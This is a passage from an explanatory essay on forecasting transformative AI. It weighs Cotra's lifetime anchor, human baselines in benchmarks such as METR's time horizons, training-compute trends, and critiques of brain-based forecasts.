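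Model size is the clearest example in the critic's favor. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model 15 times larger needs 4.2 times fewer tokens but does 15 times as much arithmetic on each, so its training takes about 3.6 times as much compute. Repeating text also saves data. Up to about four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, but they require just as much arithmetic. The critic also describes a method in which a model writes new documents based on those it already has. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, but producing the documents took extra computation.

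Some methods do save both. In one 2026 experiment, researchers first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns, each generated by a simple hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Training first on the patterns helped more than training first on ten times as many tokens of web text. The critic expects such gains to run out as researchers find the easy ones, but this is a forecast, and a factor of 1.6 is little evidence of how large the best gain might be.

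The BabyLM results are inconclusive. The challenge limits words and passes through the data but not FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so entrants can use as much computation per word as they like. In 2024, models that made more passes through the text did better. In 2025, when the organisers capped passes at ten, models in the text-only tracks that used more compute did not do noticeably better. Extra computation evidently helps only if the method uses it well.

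Estimates of the brain's computation partly support Byrnes. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of the 270 million tokens heard or read. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, used about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens, for a total of nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On these figures, the brain does almost 900 times as much computation per token but only about one-sixtieth as much in total.

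However, an 18-year-old and Llama 3.1 can do very different things, and the comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed. It also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's favoured range, the brain would have used more computation by age 18 than Llama 3.1 used in training.

The critic thinks training an AI with a person's general abilities is unlikely to take less than a thousand times the compute of the best consumer graphics card. If the card performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and training lasts a year, that minimum is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies an efficiency allowance of about 3. Byrnes's guess of a single card implies an allowance of about 1/300. Cotra's allowance of 1,000 is compatible with the critic's minimum but is about 300,000 times Byrnes's figure.

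## Choosing the people AI is compared with

Byrnes and his critic both estimated what it would take to train an AI with a person's general abilities, but people's abilities vary widely. Twenty-year-olds tend to reason faster than 60-year-olds but know fewer words. An engineer who maintains a program may take five minutes to fix a bug that takes a skilled newcomer more than an hour. "Human level" therefore has no definite meaning unless researchers specify the people's ages, training, incentives, tools and time limits.

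Researchers often leave these conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports on 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with both pictures and text. Only 49 reports included a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. A person glancing at a crowded photograph on a phone will miss things they would find in five minutes at a large monitor, so a human score is hard to interpret without these details. The reports are incomplete, but the baselines themselves may have been sound.

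*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that AI developers state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The developers reported many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

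### Doctors without reference books

A test of a medical AI system shows why the conditions matter. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through simulated medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

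The physicians were 21 American and British generalists, who correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they could not use search engines or textbooks, ask colleagues, or refer a patient to a specialist. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these are core resources of modern medicine and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

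The choice of cases also matters, because generalists would often refer patients like those in the journal's puzzles to a specialist. The puzzles therefore test generalists on work they would not normally do alone.

The test is evidence that the AI diagnoses simulated cases better than a generalist working alone from memory. It does not compare the AI with a generalist who can look things up, a specialist in the relevant disease, or a hospital team whose members can consult one another and examine the patient. A forecaster could use it as evidence that AI has surpassed unaided generalists at one part of the job, but not as evidence that it has surpassed doctors as they normally work.

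### Easy questions answered sixteen times

A model can also match people on a typical attempt but make mistakes too often for anyone to rely on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

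The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated several scores from the answers. The simplest is the chance that a single answer is right. The strictest is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score, where small error rates add up quickly because every answer has to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers right and a strict score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single answers right, only 6.6 percentage points fewer, but its strict score was 63.0%, more than 29 points lower.

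#### How consistent are people?

Four people tried each original question, with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. They worked at their own pace and typically took a minute or two. They got 80.3% of answers right. Kelly and colleagues then removed a family if fewer than three of the four people had solved its original question, or if it had ambiguous questions or other faults. On the remaining questions, people got 90.8% right.

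The best models therefore beat a typical single person on a single try, even though the researchers chose questions that people find easy and that some earlier model had got wrong. Both choices should favour people. People did worse for lack of tools, since some of their errors were slips such as leaving out a letter, but the models had no tools either.

Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are, because nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried the variants. The 90.8% gives only a rough range. If people who solve a question once would always solve it and its variants, they would get 90.8% on the strict score. If every answer instead had a separate 9.2% chance of being wrong, they would get

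0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21

or 21%. The top models' average of 85.8% is inside this range, so the test cannot establish whether they are less consistent than people. It does show that a company which needs the right answer every time should not rely on a model's score for single answers.

The mix of questions also affects the comparison. People did worst on questions about mathematics, procedures, reasoning and language, and best on questions about pictures. The models were nearly perfect at mathematics and procedures and worst on questions about pictures, which accounted for about 73% of their wrong answers. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64. A test with more counting of objects would favour people, and one with more logical deduction would favour the models, though either could fairly be called a test of basic skills.

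### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom.

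Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. The table shows the points they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
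| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 is now several generations old, so its 57% score doesn't measure current AI. The unevenness of its scores is the more lasting result. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

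The models also improved in a different order from people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches the reasoning score to fluid ability and the knowledge score to crystallised ability. GPT-4 had 8 of the 10 points for knowledge but none for reasoning. From GPT-4 to the later model, reasoning rose by seven points and knowledge by one. People reach their best reasoning early in adult life and keep adding knowledge for decades.

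#### Nobody is at their best in everything

Human abilities do not peak together, so a standard that took the best age for each one would describe nobody. The WAIS-5 intelligence-test results that Winter and colleagues analysed make it possible to work out how much this matters. Combining the highest average of any age group for speed, reasoning, working memory and verbal comprehension gives an imaginary person with an average of

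(103.5 + 101.2 + 99.5 + 103.7) ÷ 4 = 102.0

People aged 20 to 24 have the highest average of any age group, at 101.2. A standard that takes each of the four scores from the age at which it peaks is too high, but by less than one point on a scale where people typically differ from the average by 15. The choice of a single age matters more, because people aged 65 to 69 average 94.1 on the same four scores.

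A bigger difficulty is that an AI has to pass in every ability to reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test abilities educated people often have, and do not combine the knowledge of all such people into one superhuman standard. That keeps each test reasonable, but passing all ten may still be unusual. Suppose 80% of well-educated adults reach the required level in any one ability. If the abilities were unrelated, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, would reach it in all ten. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the share would be higher, but many educated adults would probably still fall short.

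Weighting the scores equally also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being good enough across all the abilities, since a severe weakness in one of them usually causes a person serious difficulty. It recalculates the scores with averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory storage. Whether that is too harsh depends on the job. A model that forgets everything between conversations could still translate documents well, but it would be poorly suited to working with others on a long project.

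*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating precisely whom it compares AI with, but notes that it leaves open whether an AI that performs only when prompted qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score measures cognitive abilities and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. The score can support a claim that AI lacks some ability that educated adults have, but it does not directly test whether AI can do a job, as Cotra's virtual human must.

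### Timing professionals on software tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares them with people at work. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, took people a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, took about eight hours.

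#### How METR timed people

For most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI models while METR recorded their screens. METR paid them bonuses for completing tasks and for finishing faster than other people. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, because the usual set-up added several seconds to every measurement.

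METR measures the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For seven research tasks, METR instead gave people eight hours to do as well as they could and used their average score as the pass mark.

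METR leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. People who succeed at a hard task are probably quicker than those who fail, so leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter and AI models look weaker. METR leaves them out because its payments encouraged people to give up early on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more, a motive that AI models don't have.

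METR also calculated a time horizon for the people themselves. It was an hour and a half, much shorter than one might expect given that METR paid them for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues think the payments made this figure artificially low. A forecaster who used it as the human level would have concluded that AI passed that level in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

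#### From successes and failures to a time horizon

METR has each model attempt every task several times, then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes people. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. With natural logarithms, the same formula can be written more simply as

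p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

When t equals h, the right side is 1 and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is five hours and β is 0.86. On a one-hour task, the odds of success are 5^0.86, or about 4 to 1, so the model succeeds 80% of the time. On a 25-hour task, it succeeds 20% of the time. This is typical of real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to complete a five-hour task. The horizon also measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, and AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

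#### The values in 2026

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the change in tasks.

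*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. By May, METR was warning on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more. The other times were estimates, so for the strongest models, the human times used for comparison were mostly judgements about how long people would take.

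On 20 November, METR published a further update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

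Some of the new tasks depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore applies mainly to software tasks whose results a computer can check, not to everything a professional does in a week.

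### Newcomers and people who know the code

The professionals METR compares AI with are skilled but new to each task. An employee usually knows the program, what has gone wrong with it before and what the company wants. METR therefore says that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor.

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on real faults and requests from one of METR's own projects, and found the contractors between 5 and 18 times slower. Three jobs that took maintainers five minutes each took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

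Three AI models attempted jobs from the same project, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One five-minute job was to write simple comments in ten files, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. But contractors often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, whereas the models could use the tools but failed to keep track of how the project fitted together.

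#### What a factor of five does to a date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to have large effects once it can do a month of work, or 167 working hours, with an even chance of success. In November 2026 the horizon is about 40 hours of a contractor's time, and it doubles every 3.6 months. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.1

which takes about seven and a half months. But if the forecaster means a month of work by an employee who is five times faster than a contractor, the AI needs a horizon of 835 contractor hours. That takes log₂ 5, or 2.3, more doublings.

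| Whose month of work | Horizon needed (contractor hours) | Doublings from 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's | 167 | 2.1 | July 2027 |
| An employee's, if 5 times faster | 835 | 4.4 | March 2028 |
| An employee's, if 18 times faster | 3,006 | 6.2 | October 2028 |

A fivefold difference in human time therefore delays the date by more than eight months, and an eighteenfold difference delays it by 15 months. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the fivefold difference would delay it by about 16 months.

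An error in the doubling time used to matter far more than an error in human time. Kwa and colleagues started from OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of a month of work. They calculated that doubling the doubling time would delay the forecast date by 4.8 years, while halving the horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years. With only about two doublings left, doubling the doubling time adds seven and a half months, a little less than a fivefold error in human time would add. The choice of people therefore matters more, relative to the doubling time, as the target gets closer.

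#### Whether the factor applies to long tasks

It is doubtful that an employee would be five times faster over a whole month. In all four comparisons, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, even though the ratio of their times ranged from 5 to 18. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project than a constant ratio. An extra hour or two would hardly change the length of a month-long task. But a month-long task may require knowing much more about a project, and new employees often take weeks to become useful. Four comparisons on short jobs are far too few to settle this, so the later dates in the table are better read as a test of how sensitive the forecast is.

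The effect of the multiple also depends on the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A month of work is far longer than 30 minutes, so a fivefold error should still matter there if difficulty keeps rising in the same way for tasks longer than those they studied.

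Differences between individual testers also affect the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change how fast they improve. But the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

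#### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have also published figures for the length of tasks that AI can complete in their own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares these figures with time horizons that other people estimated by converting models' scores on other benchmarks to METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress.

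Differences between the people are probably only part of the reason. Staff at these companies know their own projects, as METR's maintainers did, but their work is messier than a benchmark task and harder to check. Naam's comparison also uses converted scores, which may be too high. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a week on METR's tasks as a week of an AI researcher's job, though it does not show that METR measured those tasks wrongly.

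Cotra's virtual human has to do a remote employee's job, so an employee with a year in the job is a better comparison than a contractor on their first day. The lifetime anchor includes that employee's upbringing and training, but an AI model that starts work at a company still has to learn about the company's projects. That may take little extra computation, as adding one skill to a lifetime of learning does, but the model has to be able to keep what it learns, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability.

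## How forecasts built on the anchor have fared

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed implies that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Google passed that figure with a single training run in 2022, and the largest known run is now 500 times that figure. No known run has come near Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP, but developers get more out of each operation than they did in 2020. After accounting for that improvement, AI training passed her anchor in late 2024 or early 2025, about three years sooner than her assumptions implied. The world economy has not begun to grow at 20–30% a year, so either the anchor was too low, the effects of passing it take time to appear, or it measured the wrong thing.

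### Training runs since 2020

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of one brain's 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first trained with more than 10²⁶. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's next model, Grok 4, as the largest known. It used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of 10²⁸.

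Large training runs have also become common. Only 11 models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but Epoch AI counted 81 by 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

Many of these compute figures are estimates, because companies often keep the details secret. Epoch AI inferred some of them from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error hardly matters here, because the anchor itself could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

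Training compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, but no one has broken the record since Grok 4 came out in mid-2025. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, probably because competition left it too little time to scale up the later stages of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not seem much better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'.

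Companies may also have done larger training runs without disclosing them. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus a large amount of reinforcement learning. That would put them close to Grok 4.

Total spending on computing has kept rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers use much of their computing to run experiments and serve customers. The final training run is still the closest match to one person's lifetime of learning, but it leaves out the work of discovering how to train the model.

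### What Cotra expected by 2025

Cotra forecast the size of the largest runs remarkably well. At her assumed rate of price decline, a dollar would buy four times as much computation in 2025 as in 2020, so the $1 billion run she expected by then would use

10⁹ dollars × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI released Grok-3 and Grok 4 that year, at 4.6 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some of this was luck. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, somewhat less than she expected, but her calculation also didn't account for companies training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest language-model training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. This lengthening will probably end soon, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic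 sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027.

Under her assumptions, better algorithms would have cut the lifetime anchor's requirement from 10²⁸ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²⁷ by 2025, roughly nine times the compute available for the largest training run. At the rates she assumed for later years, developers would close that gap in just under three years. Someone who relied only on the lifetime anchor in 2020 would therefore have forecast transformative AI for about the end of 2027.

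Cotra gave the anchor a 5% weight, so it barely affected her combined forecast. In 2022 she moved the forecast's median from about 2050 to 2040.

### Why algorithms improved faster than expected

Cotra was much less accurate about algorithms. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject and spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, covered only six models. The newest, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet did in 2012 to reach the same performance.

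Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI than for narrow benchmarks, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but could not aim directly at a model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were sensible, but progress turned out to be faster than she assumed. She had assumed that the compute needed to develop a model of a given ability would halve every two to three years. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of three each year, which means that it halves every seven and a half months.

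In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander examined the mistake and wrote that later research showed measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. By 2012 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's threefold figure also includes better training data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is imprecise.

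A few critics noticed early that Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was the forecast's weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing how little evidence supported it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that progress would be faster. He also objected that Cotra had used a single value instead of a range, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

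Alexander had missed the problem in his own test in 2022. In his first article on the report for Astral Codex Ten, he assumed faster algorithmic progress, but also slower hardware progress, lower spending and different weights for the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Because he changed these assumptions together, the pessimistic changes hid the effect of the faster algorithmic progress.

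### Davidson's model and the 2025 check

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach in 2023. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to Open Philanthropy's abstract, his best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute is the physical amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

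In Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, spending and algorithmic progress respond to what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that investors spend more as powerful AI gets closer. AI also begins to do some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything. Alexander reports that these additions moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2040 for the settings Davidson chose.

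In 2025 John Crox checked the model's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. They expected algorithms to contribute a factor of 1.3 a year, but they contributed 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The rest comes from underestimating growth in physical compute by a factor of about 1.3 a year, close to the 1.4 that Epoch AI found for longer training runs.

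These rates are approximate. Alexander uses a factor of 3.6 a year both for the growth in effective compute that the forecasters expected and for the actual growth in physical compute. Epoch AI now estimates that physical compute has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, which would make effective compute grow by a factor of 15 a year. No single rate describes Cotra's forecast, because she expected growth to be fast until 2025 and slow afterwards.

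The error matters for Davidson's question. Even without any acceleration, a 10,000-fold increase takes 7.2 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but only 3.9 years at 10.7 times a year.

When Crox put the new data into Davidson's model, its date for full automation moved to around 2030. The faster growth alone only brought the date forward to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The original requirement came mostly from Cotra's anchors, so the 2030 date relies on a guess about what current AI can do in place of a comparison with the brain.

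### When training passed the anchor

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year from there, the time needed to reach 10²⁸ is

log(10²⁸ ÷ (3 × 10²³)) ÷ log(10.7) = 4.52 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 4.4 years

which ends in late 2024.

This calculation leaves out Cotra's hundredfold limit on algorithmic gains for the lifetime anchor. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, gains would have reached that limit by the summer of 2024. After that, only physical compute counts, and a run has to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3 did so in February 2025, so the limit delays the crossing by only a few months.

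The assumed speed of algorithmic progress makes a larger difference.

| Assumption | When training reaches the anchor |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 10.7 times a year | Late 2024 |
| The same rate for algorithms, with Cotra's hundredfold limit | February 2025, with Grok-3 |
| Effective compute grows 3.6 times a year | Mid-2028 |
| Largest known run, with algorithms improving as slowly as Cotra assumed | Not by December 2026, when it is at about a fifth |
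| Largest known run, with no allowance for algorithms | Not by December 2026, when it is at a twentieth |

The first two rows fit the evidence on algorithms best, but they rest on an extrapolation, because nobody has used 10²⁸ FLOP to train a model with the methods of 2020. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by finding the least computation needed to reach abilities that older methods also had. If the older methods could never have learned some of what current models can do, no amount of extra computation would make them equivalent, and "10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods" would not describe any real system.

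### Three readings of the result

The simplest reading is that the anchor was too low. Training compute passed it about two years ago, and transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, has not arrived. Her virtual human has to be able to do a remote employee's job. Epoch AI ran a similar test in November 2026, giving six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

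This counts against the lifetime hypothesis less than one might think. Even if the hypothesis were true, there was only an even chance that Cotra's median of 10²⁸ would be enough. Suppose the other anchors gave almost no chance of success by that point. The failure would then reduce her 5% weight to

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

which is a modest change for a forecast with so much else in doubt.

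Another reading is that the anchor was about right and the effects forecast from it are now appearing. AI has begun to produce research results that people had sought for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

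AI is also starting to do the work that produces better AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading work under supervision is less than doing it alone. Even if the true share were half as large, the rise over six months would be large. Davidson's model includes this feedback, which could plausibly lead to economic growth on the scale of Cotra's definition within a few years.

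These two readings are hard to tell apart. When effective compute grows about tenfold a year, an anchor that is 100 times too low implies the same date as a correct anchor whose effect takes two years to appear. At that rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ FLOP in late 2027 and the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in early 2031. If transformative AI arrives around 2029, supporters of several anchors could therefore say theirs was close.

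The last reading is that the anchor measured the wrong thing. It rests on the assumption that a certain amount of training produces all of an adult's abilities at the same time, but AI models proved famous conjectures before they could do an ordinary employee's work. Some recent gains also came from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, which training FLOP doesn't include. Models also learned quite differently from a human child, using a hundred thousand times as many words and much less computation on each.

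Cotra trusted the lifetime anchor least, but of her anchors it came closest to the date when AI began to do serious research. Her efficiency allowance of 1,000 was largely a guess, however, and an allowance of 10 or 100,000 would have moved the anchor's date about two years earlier or later, respectively. Because she chose the number so loosely, the close date is weak evidence that machines need to learn for the equivalent of a human life.

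### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that no biological anchor could work. He thought brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

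In 2022, Alexander offered another comparison, in which a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. He notices that the moon already does, and predicts spaceships for the year when shipbuilders can make a vessel as big as the moon. Ships were getting bigger, so the trend would have been sound, but the moon's size had nothing to do with when people could travel through space.

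Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s to succeed, people would probably find better ones first.

Defenders of the report replied that its argument did not depend on machines working like brains. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and any cleverer method would only bring the date forward. On this view, the calculation gives what Epoch AI's guide to the report calls a "soft upper bound". This is a fair defence of the higher anchors, but it is weaker for the lifetime anchor, which is so low that a machine could easily need more compute. Cotra herself used the combined result as a central estimate, because unforeseen obstacles could also make AI arrive later.

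*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replies instead that forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. But Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would come in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Because the method gave Moravec two dates 30 years apart, another forecaster's good date is only weak evidence that it works. These early forecasts also ignored the cost of training, so a good date could have come from errors that cancelled out.

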